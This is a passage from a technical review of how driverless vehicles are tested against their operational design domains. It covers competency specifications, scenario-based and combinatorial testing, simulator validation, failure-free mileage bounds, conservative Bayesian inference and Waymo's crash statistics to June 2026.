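Shinde and colleagues then combine each competency, b, with one setting of the ODD's parameters, ω. Each pair (b, ω) defines a family of scenarios with its own entry conditions and pass criteria. In their example, b is a lane change and ω is a three-lane highway with lanes 3.6 metres wide, at night, in rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle is cutting into the target lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision. The minimum time to collision that the lorry must keep is 20% higher because of the rain and darkness. Shinde and colleagues stress that the 20% is only illustrative.

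Crossing competencies with ODD conditions is useful because it forces someone to consider how rain or darkness affects the pass mark for every competency. It also produces far too many combinations to test. A ten-attribute ODD can have almost ten million combinations of conditions, and pairing each with 21 competencies gives more than 200 million pairs.

The list of 21 competencies has no entry for roadworks, although PEGASUS has a layer for them. The paper also states that the hub group has the highest proportion of competencies that need steering and speed control together, but its table shows one of five for hubs, three of eight for highways and two of eight for cities. It specifies three competencies fully, but apart from the 20%, their thresholds are symbols without numbers. The paper reports that engineers have used the taxonomy to specify rules for a system that chooses a vehicle's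 trajectory. This suggests that the format is practical, but not that these are the right 21 competencies.

### An unprotected left turn in the rain

The small-town robotaxi's unprotected left turn is an example of a competency specified with numbers. In a town that drives on the right, this is a turn across oncoming traffic without its own signal phase. In the US data that Thorn and colleagues used, left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle accounted for about a tenth of crashes between two light vehicles. The fields below follow the template by Shinde and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

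| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| ODD context | Crossroads or T-junction; 50 km/h limit; wet asphalt; rain above 2.5 and up to 7.6 mm/h |
| Trigger | The route needs a left turn, and the junction has no separate left-turn signal |
| Entry | Any traffic light is green; the nearest oncoming vehicle is at least 7.7 seconds away; the pedestrian crossing on the exit road is clear and likely to stay clear; the exit road has room for the whole car |
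| Exit | The car is centred in its new lane, with the junction and the crossing behind it |
| Objects and events | Oncoming vehicles and cyclists, including any hidden behind a waiting van; oncoming vehicles that also turn left; pedestrians on or near the exit crossing; signal changes |
| ODD sensitivity | The gap threshold is 6.5 seconds on dry roads and 7.7 seconds in this rain |

The gap threshold τ is the sum of three times:

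τ = t + √(2s/a) + m

Here t is the 0.5-second delay between deciding to go and moving. The square root is the time the car needs to cover a distance s from a standstill at acceleration a. The distance s is 12 metres, which is 7 metres to the far edge of the oncoming lane plus 5 metres for the car's length. The last term, m, is a safety margin.

On a dry road the robotaxi accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and clears the lane in 4.0 seconds. With a margin of 2.0 seconds, the threshold is 6.5 seconds. On a wet road it accelerates at 1.2 m/s² and needs 4.5 seconds. The margin must also be longer, because the oncoming driver may need to brake if the robotaxi hesitates halfway. From 50 km/h, braking takes 14 metres at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 24 metres at 4 m/s² on a wet one. The extra 10 metres is about 0.7 seconds of travel at that speed, so the margin becomes 2.7 seconds and the threshold becomes 7.7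 seconds.

In 7.7 seconds an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 107 metres, and one speeding at 65 km/h covers 139. The robotaxi must therefore detect oncoming cars at about 140 metres in moderate rain and estimate their speed. If its sensors reach only 90 metres in such rain, an oncoming car could be too close for a safe turn and still go undetected. Writing the competency would then have exposed a mistake in the ODD, and the makers would have to either route the robotaxi around unprotected left turns when it rains or exclude that rain from the ODD.

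Pedestrians complicate the turn because a robotaxi that stops for them halfway blocks the oncoming lane. The turn takes five seconds, and someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time, so the robotaxi has to check the pavement for about 7 metres on either side of the crossing before it sets off. Thorn and colleagues include pedestrians walking on the pavement among their events but assign no response to them. That may be reasonable for a car driving straight ahead, but not for this turn.

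The metrics come from SAE J3237, a set of measures for automated driving that SAE International issued in August 2025. It groups them by the data they need: "black box" metrics need nothing from the automated driving system, "grey box" metrics need its status, and "white box" metrics need its internal data. Shinde and colleagues select four black-box metrics for the left turn. They give no thresholds, so the ones here are again invented:

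- **Safety Envelope Violation:** the oncoming vehicle could reach the robotaxi's path less than 2.5 seconds after the robotaxi has cleared it.
- **Traffic Law Violation:** the robotaxi turns on a red light or fails to give way.
- **Crash Instance:** the robotaxi touches anyone or anything.
- **Event Response Time Violation:** a pedestrian heads for the crossing, and the robotaxi takes more than one second to react.

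A robotaxi that waited at the junction indefinitely would meet all four criteria, so its makers could improve its safety scores by making it too cautious to be useful. The specification therefore needs a fifth criterion, for instance that the car takes any gap of at least 10 seconds when the crossing and the exit road are clear.

An observer at the roadside could measure all of this with cameras, but could not tell whether the car had detected the rain. Suppose the robotaxi wrongly applies its dry threshold of 6.5 seconds in the rain, but every gap it accepts that afternoon is longer than 8 seconds. It passes, and the fault shows only on a busier day. To find the fault sooner, the testers would need the car's internal data, or would have to present the car with a gap of about 7 seconds in the rain and check that it waits.

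### The case for a common list

A town council cannot compare two robotaxis that have both passed a left-turn test if each manufacturer defines the left turn differently. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and colleagues (2025) argue for harmonised competencies in *Exploring the potential of standardized behaviour competencies in automated driving systems*, partly because regulations and standards already use the idea inconsistently. They propose a pool of manoeuvres that a car could combine into any route from one point to another. They define each manoeuvre by an initial condition, an expected behaviour and a final condition. They also want competencies to be robust, ethical and lawful, where "robust" means that the car is aware of its passengers and its ODD, and can both plan and carry out the manoeuvre.

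The pool is attractive because engineers can check whether it is complete. The small-town robotaxi has 40 km of streets, so an engineer could go through every junction and confirm that the pool contains each turn. But this check covers only routes. Events such as meeting a bullock aren't part of any route, so they still need a separate list, which nobody can check against a map.

Regulators could sensibly standardise the names, the template and the method of calculation, and leave each developer to justify its own numbers. The council could then see why one robotaxi needs a gap of 7.7 seconds and another needs 6. A single gap threshold for all vehicles would be a mistake, because under the formula above a 16-metre lorry that accelerates at 0.8 m/s² would need almost 11 seconds in the same rain.

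### Objections to competency lists

A competency test resembles a human driving test. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle Using the Driving Assessment (DA) Methodology* (2024), for example, scores an automated vehicle in a simulator on scenarios from a "driver licensing test" by Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. In one scenario, another car turns left across the automated vehicle's path.

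A human driving test can take less than an hour because the examiner already knows a great deal about the candidate. Someone who gives way to one pedestrian will almost certainly give way to a pedestrian carrying a mattress, and will know without being tested that deep water is dangerous. An examiner cannot assume either of a machine. A list of competencies for machines therefore has to include abilities that human tests never cover, which helps explain why Waymo's list has an entry for open doors. It also has to cover much more variation within each item, such as pedestrians of many shapes, in many kinds of clothing and light.

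Courtesy and judgement are hard to quantify. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, several of whom work at Waymo, reviewed attempts to define good driving and found no consensus on which qualities matter most, partly because that depends on the situation. One international standard, ISO 39003, calls for "respect and kindness to other road users", which the reviewers consider laudable but of little practical help. Engineers can measure some related qualities, such as smoothness, which they assess by looking for low jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

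Even responses to danger, where the aim is clear, are difficult to standardise. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two mathematical models of a competent driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024, cited in Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) compared both models with records of real driving and found that one generally reacted later than the human drivers and the other earlier.

At a left turn, an oncoming driver might slow down and flash the headlights to let the robotaxi go first. A person would usually accept, but the robotaxi detects only a four-second gap and stays where it is, so both cars wait. This hesitation is annoying and perhaps makes the car less reliable, but it is seldom dangerous, and manufacturers can reduce it by adding rules. Cases where good judgement means breaking a rule are harder. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation expects automated cars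 to cope safely when they have to cross a double line to pass a broken-down vehicle. If a test treated every crossed line as a violation, it would penalise the correct behaviour.

The most serious objection to specifying competencies separately is that a car can have every one and still fail when it needs two at once. Suppose the robotaxi has passed its tests for left turns and for giving way to ambulances. It is halfway across the oncoming lane when an ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on. Giving way normally means stopping to let the ambulance pass, but stopping there would block the ambulance and all other traffic. The robotaxi should finish the turn and then pull over, but neither test checked whether it would.

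Testing every pair of competencies is feasible in simulation, since the 47 entries from PATH and Waymo make 1,081 pairs, but it only partly tests how they combine, because each pair can overlap at many different moments and in many ODD conditions. The templates help little with this. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that theirs defines when a vehicle enters and leaves each behaviour but not how it moves from one to another, and they found no formal specification of such transitions in the published literature. AVSC accepts that a car may need several behaviours at once, and describes an assessment of competencies as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further work. That description seems about right. A robotaxi that fails the left turn in moderate rain should not carry passengers in that rain, whatever its other scores, and one that passes should then face a harder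 test, such as the same turn with an ambulance behind it.

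## Turning domains and competencies into tests

The left turn in moderate rain has an entry condition, metrics and pass marks, but engineers cannot run it as a test yet because the specification does not set the oncoming car's speed or the pedestrians' positions. They settle these details in stages, and at each stage they pick some cases and leave out many more.

### From a sentence to one test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduced three levels of detail that later work has widely adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range or, as *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) adds, a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. With invented values, the left turn looks like this:

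| Level | Left turn in moderate rain |
|---|---|
| Functional | The robotaxi turns left at a crossroads in moderate rain while a car approaches from the opposite direction and a pedestrian stands near the exit crossing |
| Logical | Rain 2.5–7.6 mm/h; oncoming car 30–65 km/h; gap 4–12 seconds; pedestrian 0–20 m from the crossing; day or night |
| Concrete | Rain 5 mm/h; oncoming car 50 km/h; gap 7.0 seconds (97 m); pedestrian 15 m from the crossing; day |

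Only the concrete scenario can be run. It becomes a test case once it has pass and fail criteria, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the first version of ISO 21448. Here the robotaxi passes if it waits, because 7.0 seconds is less than its wet-road threshold of 7.7 seconds. The pedestrian's position matters too, because a pedestrian standing 3 metres from the crossing would make the robotaxi wait anyway, so it would pass even if it wrongly applied its dry-road threshold of 6.5 seconds.

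Fixing a scenario's starting values may not determine how it ends. For example, an oncoming driver who starts at 50 km/h might brake if the robotaxi edges forward. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories.

People usually write the functional scenarios, and anything they overlook is missing from every later level. ISO 34502, an international framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, makes the search for dangers more systematic by sorting them into those that affect perception, traffic and vehicle control. For the left turn, these might be glare off wet asphalt, an oncoming driver who accelerates, and tyres that slip as the car pulls away. ISO 34505 covers the later steps of evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them.

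### Pairs and triples of conditions

Suppose the engineers divide each of the ten attributes in the robotaxi's ODD into four values, such as no rain, drizzle, light rain and moderate rain. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per combination, a simulator would take about two years to test the left turn alone.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering combinations of only a few values at a time. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, call a test set pairwise if every combination of values for any two attributes occurs at least once. Two attributes with four values each have 4 × 4 = 16 such combinations, and each test can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 16 tests. For triples, the minimum is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Sixteen tests are enough for pairwise coverage of up to five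 such attributes, but ten attributes need more. Suppose the engineers end up with 30.

A set of 30 tests that covers every pair of values will reveal any fault that two values always trigger together, unless another condition in the same test hides it. If a low sun and a wet road together always blind the cameras, at least one test will contain both. The set may miss a fault that also requires a pedestrian in dark clothes, because 30 tests can contain at most 30 of the 64 combinations for any three attributes. One metric in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) measures this coverage as the share of attribute groups for which the tests include at least a chosen proportion of the value combinations. At a threshold of 50%, the 30 tests score 100% for pairs and 0% for triples.

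Pairwise sets are also poor at finding intermittent faults. If the robotaxi misses a pedestrian in one of every 50 runs under the same conditions, a single test has a 98% chance of passing. The sets leave out timing too, because no ODD attribute has a value for an ambulance arriving halfway through the turn.

### How full coverage can hide a gap

Engineers can measure coverage of ODD attributes, of competencies or of the parameter space within one scenario. Suppose they run two tests, a left turn on a dry day and giving way to a pedestrian on a rainy night. The tests include both competencies, both kinds of weather and both kinds of light, so coverage is 100% for competencies and for attributes. But they cover only two of the eight combinations, and they don't test whether the robotaxi can turn left in the rain.

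Coverage of the parameter space can mislead in the same way. The engineers might divide the range of gaps from 4 to 12 seconds into eight one-second bands and run one test in each. A robotaxi that wrongly uses its dry-road threshold in the rain misbehaves only when the gap is between 6.5 and 7.7 seconds. If the tests in the 6-to-7 and 7-to-8 second bands use gaps of 6.2 and 7.9 seconds, the car passes all eight tests. Evenly spread tests score better on some metrics, such as discrepancy, but here it would be better to put several tests close to 7.7 seconds, where the correct behaviour changes.

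Scenarios taken from recorded traffic raise a further question, because the recordings may themselves have gaps. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, therefore measure separately how well the collected scenarios cover the ODD and how well they cover the recordings. For the ODD, they label scenarios with tags and count N(L, C), the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L:

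coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. Coverage reaches 100% when each pairing occurs at least n times.

They tried this with 10 categories and 18 tags on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, and the rarest pairing occurred 12 times. However, all 18 tags describe vehicles, their positions and their movements, and none describes weather or light, so the 100% coverage provides no evidence about rain.

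The TNO researchers checked how much of the recorded time fell into at least one category. About 75% did, rising to 100% when they added a category for having no vehicle ahead. They point out that categories as broad as "driving on motorway" would also cover 100% of the time while leaving out important details, such as the path of a nearby vehicle. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of tags and categories used to calculate it.

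### Giving the conditions probabilities

A pairwise set does not reflect how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock's technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026) adds these frequencies. The modeller starts with a structured list of the things and conditions in the ODD, divides each attribute into classes, and then enters how often each class occurs overall, for instance from weather records. These frequencies are called marginal distributions.

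The modeller then describes how attributes depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as no snow in hot weather, and others follow a curve, such as the rise and fall of temperature over a day. An algorithm looks for a joint distribution, which gives every combination of attribute values a probability. This distribution must keep the marginal frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow. Wiesbrock treats this as an optimal transport problem, which means matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty for departures from the curve. A noise setting loosens the match, so that fog can still occasionally occur around midday.

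Dependencies between conditions can change the tests considerably. Suppose light fog occurs in 5% of hours and early morning makes up 25% of hours. Foggy early mornings would make up 1.25% of hours if the two were independent, but 5% if fog occurred only in the early morning. A sample of 10,000 tests would contain about 125 foggy early mornings in the first case and 500 in the second, although the marginal frequencies are the same.

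To draw a test, a program picks a class for each attribute according to the joint distribution, then exact values within those classes. In the report's railway example, it might draw a high-speed line, then a few long, gentle curves, and then the signals and the weather. Within a class, every value should be about equally likely to make the system fail. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis and admits that one can hardly refine the classes systematically until it holds. For the left turn, a class of "gaps from 6 to 8 seconds" would violate the hypothesis.

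Wiesbrock uses the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show why frequencies matter. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Testers who have results from a badly balanced set can reweight them to match the modelled frequencies if the set includes every class that matters.

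The 2026 report has no new comparison with other methods and relies on experiments by Wiesbrock and Großmann. In one, they tested an object detector on images chosen to cover pairs, triples or groups of four properties, and none of these selections reproduced the developer's quality figures. In the other, they tested a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy figure was about 0.955. Choosing test images uniformly across combinations gave a markedly different figure. Sampling by marginal frequencies, taken either from the data set or from their own estimates, gave a much closer one, and adding dependencies brought it closer still.

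These results are encouraging but limited. In the pedestrian experiment, the test images came from the training data and the target was the developer's own figure. The experiment therefore shows that the right frequencies can recover a known average, but not that anyone can model the frequencies of a real street. Combinatorial sets are meant to find faults rather than estimate averages. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 100,000 trips, a representative sample of 10,000 trips will miss it about 90% of the time. Makers therefore need representative tests to estimate how the car performs on average, and deliberately chosen ones to look for rare faults.

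### Simulation, track and road

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules draw on a UN working group's method that combines several kinds of evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the method's five pillars, which the table applies to the left turn.

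| Pillar | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour across thousands of gaps, speeds and rain intensities, including near-crashes | Depends on the models of sensors, vehicles and people |
| Test track | How the real sensors and brakes perform in a repeatable situation | Few runs, with dummies and artificial rain |
| Public road | Behaviour among real drivers, including events nobody planned | Rare conditions seldom occur, and testers cannot repeat them |
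| Audit | Whether the maker has sound procedures for finding and fixing faults | Does not observe the turn itself |
| In-service monitoring | How the turn goes across the whole fleet after release | Finds faults only after they can affect the public |

Op den Camp and de Gelder propose a procedure for turning domains and competencies into tests because, they say, the working group does not supply the tools to do it. Engineers describe the ODD and the requirements, then search databases of recorded and expert-written scenarios. Because each database covers a limited area and has its own format, European projects are building a common interface to search them together. The engineers derive test scenarios from the results and assign each to simulation, a test track or the road. Finally, they check the car's responses and whether the tests cover the ODD well enough.

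The evidence needed depends on the type of requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the maker can supply a table of tests with a pass or fail for each. For a general requirement, such as avoiding every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, the maker also has to argue which collisions those are. For a soft requirement, such as keeping the car stable in its lane, the maker shows how the car responds, and the authority can make spot checks.

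Engineers can also use the procedure to estimate risk. They multiply each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the harm, then add the results. A common scenario with a low crash probability can therefore contribute more to the total than a rare, dangerous one. The crash probabilities come from simulation, so the estimate can be no more accurate than the simulator.

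*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from road data and generation tools, but it reported no established method for deciding when the scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough. One participant warned that scenarios generated to be critical can become unlike real driving. A failure in such a scenario may therefore be due to a fault in the scenario rather than in the car.

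### Establishing a simulator's credibility

The UN's draft regulation requires manufacturers to show that simulation, track tests and road tests are all credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Union's rules, published on EUR-Lex, also provide for criteria to assess results from virtual tools. Op den Camp and de Gelder list what needs validation, including the scenario database, the sampling method, the track equipment, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people, but they leave aside how to validate them.

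The basic way to check a simulator is to run the same concrete scenarios in it and on a track. Engineers should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and compare the simulator with track runs they did not use to tune it. Suppose that in rain of 3 mm/h the robotaxi detects an oncoming car at 150 metres in the simulator and 146 metres on the track. At 7 mm/h the distances are 145 and 95 metres. The left turn requires detection at about 140 metres, so in the heavier rain the robotaxi would pass the simulated test even though it cannot detect oncoming cars early enough to turn. Engineers could still use the simulator for lighter rain, where the two results are close.

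Comparing only the outcomes could miss this. With a gap of 5 seconds, the robotaxi would wait both in the simulator and on the track, even at 7 mm/h, because the oncoming car is well within 95 metres. The comparison therefore has to include intermediate quantities such as detection distance. A regulator also has to check that later tests stay within the range the engineers validated. Under a European Commission proposal on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), virtual tests that assessors use to check a maker's claims for themselves should stay within that range.

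### Estimating what nobody has listed

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as a sensor that works as designed but cannot see through spray. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A left turn with a 12-second gap | A flooded street |
| **Unknown** | A harmless event that nobody has considered | A funeral procession, if nobody has considered it |

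Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the car or restricting its ODD, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards by driving, analysing records and exploring in simulation, and can add each one they find to the tests. Coverage applies only to known scenarios, so a maker could test every entry on its list without knowing whether the list includes 99% or 60% of what the car will meet.

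The robotaxi's makers can still estimate how much they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimator, set out in *NOVA* (2026), estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the makers sort 10,000 encounters at junctions into types, and 12 types occur only once. The estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At 200 encounters a day, the robotaxi would meet a new type about every four days.

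However, the estimate is uncertain. *NOVA* gives general error bounds of the order of 1/√N for N observations. For 10,000 observations, that is about one percentage point, or eight times the estimate. The method also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so an estimate from summer driving does not apply to November.

Seeing a condition once is rarely enough to assess how a car performs in it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions with too little data. If the makers want at least 30 examples of each condition, the blind-spot mass is the total probability of meeting a condition that has fewer than 30.

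Another approach estimates how much data would make an unseen category unlikely. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the highD dataset to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added an imaginary category with a small frequency p and simulated how many scenes they would need to see every category at least once, with 95% confidence.

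A category with frequency p is missing from n scenes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a frequency of one in 100,000, this is 300,000 scenes, and the simulations gave about the same number for all three sets of categories. For one in 1,000, the simulations gave 3,853 scenes with 64 categories but 29,986 with 128, because some of the existing categories were much rarer than one in 1,000. The training set had 9,841 scenes, which is enough for the first figure but not the second. Using fewer categories reduces the data needed but groups dissimilar scenes together.

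Even 300,000 scenes could miss categories that a fleet would meet every day. If the scenes followed one another without a break, a category with a frequency of one in 100,000 would occur about once in 83 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it about 12 times a day. The researchers also balanced their data to include roughly equal numbers of lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and scenes in which the car kept its lane, so the frequencies differ from those on a real motorway.

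A more basic problem is recognising a new category when one appears. Roßberg and colleagues note that predefined tags cannot detect scenarios outside their list, but their own network assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, using only the positions and speeds of vehicles. It would probably classify a funeral procession as slow, dense traffic, and the estimate of what remains unseen would not change.

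## Estimating reliability inside the domain

Tests on chosen scenarios can show that the robotaxi makes its left turn correctly, but not how often it will fail in a year of ordinary service. To estimate that, engineers count failures over a known exposure inside the ODD, such as miles, hours or turns. This is easy for failures that happen every week. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare that a fleet may go years without one, so engineers first need to know how much evidence of reliability a record with no such harm provides.

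### The failure-free bound

As in the earlier calculation for dry roads and heavy rain, a car that fails at a constant rate of λ per mile has a probability of e^(−λn) of driving n miles without a failure. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that n failure-free miles leave plausible at 95% confidence:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the car would have had at least a 95% chance of failing within n units of exposure. Exposure can also be a count of behaviours. If a robotaxi makes 3,000 unprotected left turns in moderate rain without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 such turns. At ten such turns per rainy day, collecting this evidence takes 300 rainy days.

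In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

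Other aims need far more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, with the human rates per 100 million miles in the headings.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without any failure, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
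| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car is only 5% better than people, the mileage needed to demonstrate fewer deaths grows to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. That still holds for deaths, but fleets already in service have driven enough miles to assess injuries. Waymo runs about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles with no human driver.

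### Three assumptions behind the bound

The 3/n bound holds only if the car stays the same, the future mix of conditions matches the past one, and failures on different miles are independent.

A reliability estimate depends on the mix of driving conditions, which is easy to forget. When engineers discussed the RAND figures on a mailing list, one read from a graph that a million miles would be enough to assess reliability in terms of crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Applying a driving record to a different mix of conditions requires a separate argument.

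Software updates break the first assumption. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles, so even if no deaths occur, the upper bound on its death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Pooling the versions gives a much tighter bound, but only if we assume the newest one is no worse than the rest. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and it assesses each new release separately before deployment. Pooling seems reasonable for estimating the fleet's past performance, but the pooled data are weaker evidence about newly deployed software.

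Faults shared by a whole fleet break the independence assumption. For example, low sun on wet asphalt might blind the cameras of every car on one evening in 50. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 600,000 miles in a 30-day month. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is five per million miles. But there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that the dangerous light never appears during the month. Adding another hundred cars would halve the bound without making that light any more likely to appear, so the engineers need to test on more evenings.

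*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption for a driverless fleet. In its model, each failure increases the further driving needed to restore confidence, and consecutive failures increase it more.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Makers usually have evidence about a car beyond its road record, from simulations, track tests and audits. Bayesian inference lets them express this evidence as a prior distribution over possible failure rates, then update it with the miles driven. The result is also easier to interpret. Bayesian 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, whereas classical 95% confidence means that a car with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record.

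A full prior must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues avoid this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) by asking the assessor only for a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

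Suppose an assessor has prior confidence T that the rate is at most e, and wants to show that it is at most a larger figure p. The most pessimistic prior puts all of T exactly at e, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the remaining 1 − T just above p, where the car fails the claim so narrowly that clean miles count against it as little as possible. After n failure-free miles, Bayes' theorem gives a worst-case confidence of:

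T(1 − e)ⁿ / [T(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − T)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% when the first term in the denominator is 19 times the second, or when n is about ln(19(1 − T)/T)/(p − e). With p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and e at a tenth of that, the requirement depends heavily on T:

| Prior confidence T | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 million |
| 0.7 | 214 million |
| 0.9 | 76 million |
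| 0.94 | 20 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

At T = 0.5 the method requires more driving than the classical 275 million miles, and it requires less only when T exceeds about 0.56. At T = 0.95 the assessor already has the required confidence before any driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example that needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million, which is what the formula gives when T is 0.9 and e is a hundredth of p.

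Conservative Bayesian inference no longer reduces the required mileage once deaths occur. In the 2020 paper's example of 43 deaths, the number expected over five billion miles at a rate 20% below the human one, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. The prior put most of its weight on very low rates, at which 43 deaths are almost impossible, so nearly all the weight moves to rates above p. Even one death makes the formula unusable as it stands. The most pessimistic prior could place T at a rate of practically zero, where a death would be almost impossible, and the final confidence would then fall to zero. To prevent this, the assessor also has to state a minimum plausible rate.

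### Where prior confidence can come from

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test driving required to a feasible amount. The assessor then has to justify that confidence in a death rate a tenth of the human one, or about one death in 917 million miles. No test programme can observe such a low rate directly.

The prior must at least come from evidence other than the n miles, or the assessor counts the same driving twice. The record of an earlier software version can support the prior, provided the assessor leaves that version's miles out of n and the maker can show that the update is unlikely to have made the car worse. A history of harmless updates would help to show this.

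Simulations of fatal crashes are another possible source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but not about deaths that only a machine would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them.

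An assessor might also use injury crashes to estimate fatal ones. If a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, it probably has fewer fatal crashes too. But the reduction in fatal crashes will be as large only if the fleet's injury crashes are no more likely to kill than those of human drivers. A fault that appears mainly at high speed would make them more likely to kill.

Makers could also check their own judgement. A company that claimed 90% confidence in meeting an injury-rate target for each of its last 20 releases should have met the target about 18 times. Makers can do this for injuries, which are frequent enough to count. For deaths, T = 0.9 at a tenth of the human rate looks hard to defend at present, and an assessor who uses it should also publish the results for T = 0.5 and T = 0.7.

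### Waymo's record to June 2026

The largest public record of driverless operation is Waymo's. In an update of 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) compared its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles on surface streets and excludes motorways, where the company has driven little so far. Waymo took its own crash data from reports that a federal order has required since 2021, and the human data from police records in the same areas.

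The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles. The 95% intervals are Poisson intervals, calculated from the numbers of crashes that Waymo's figures imply.

| Outcome | Waymo | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 0.03–0.08 | 1.06 | 95% |
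| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the count could still rise because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after it gets the police report. The last row is based on about 183 crashes, compared with roughly 1,024 expected.

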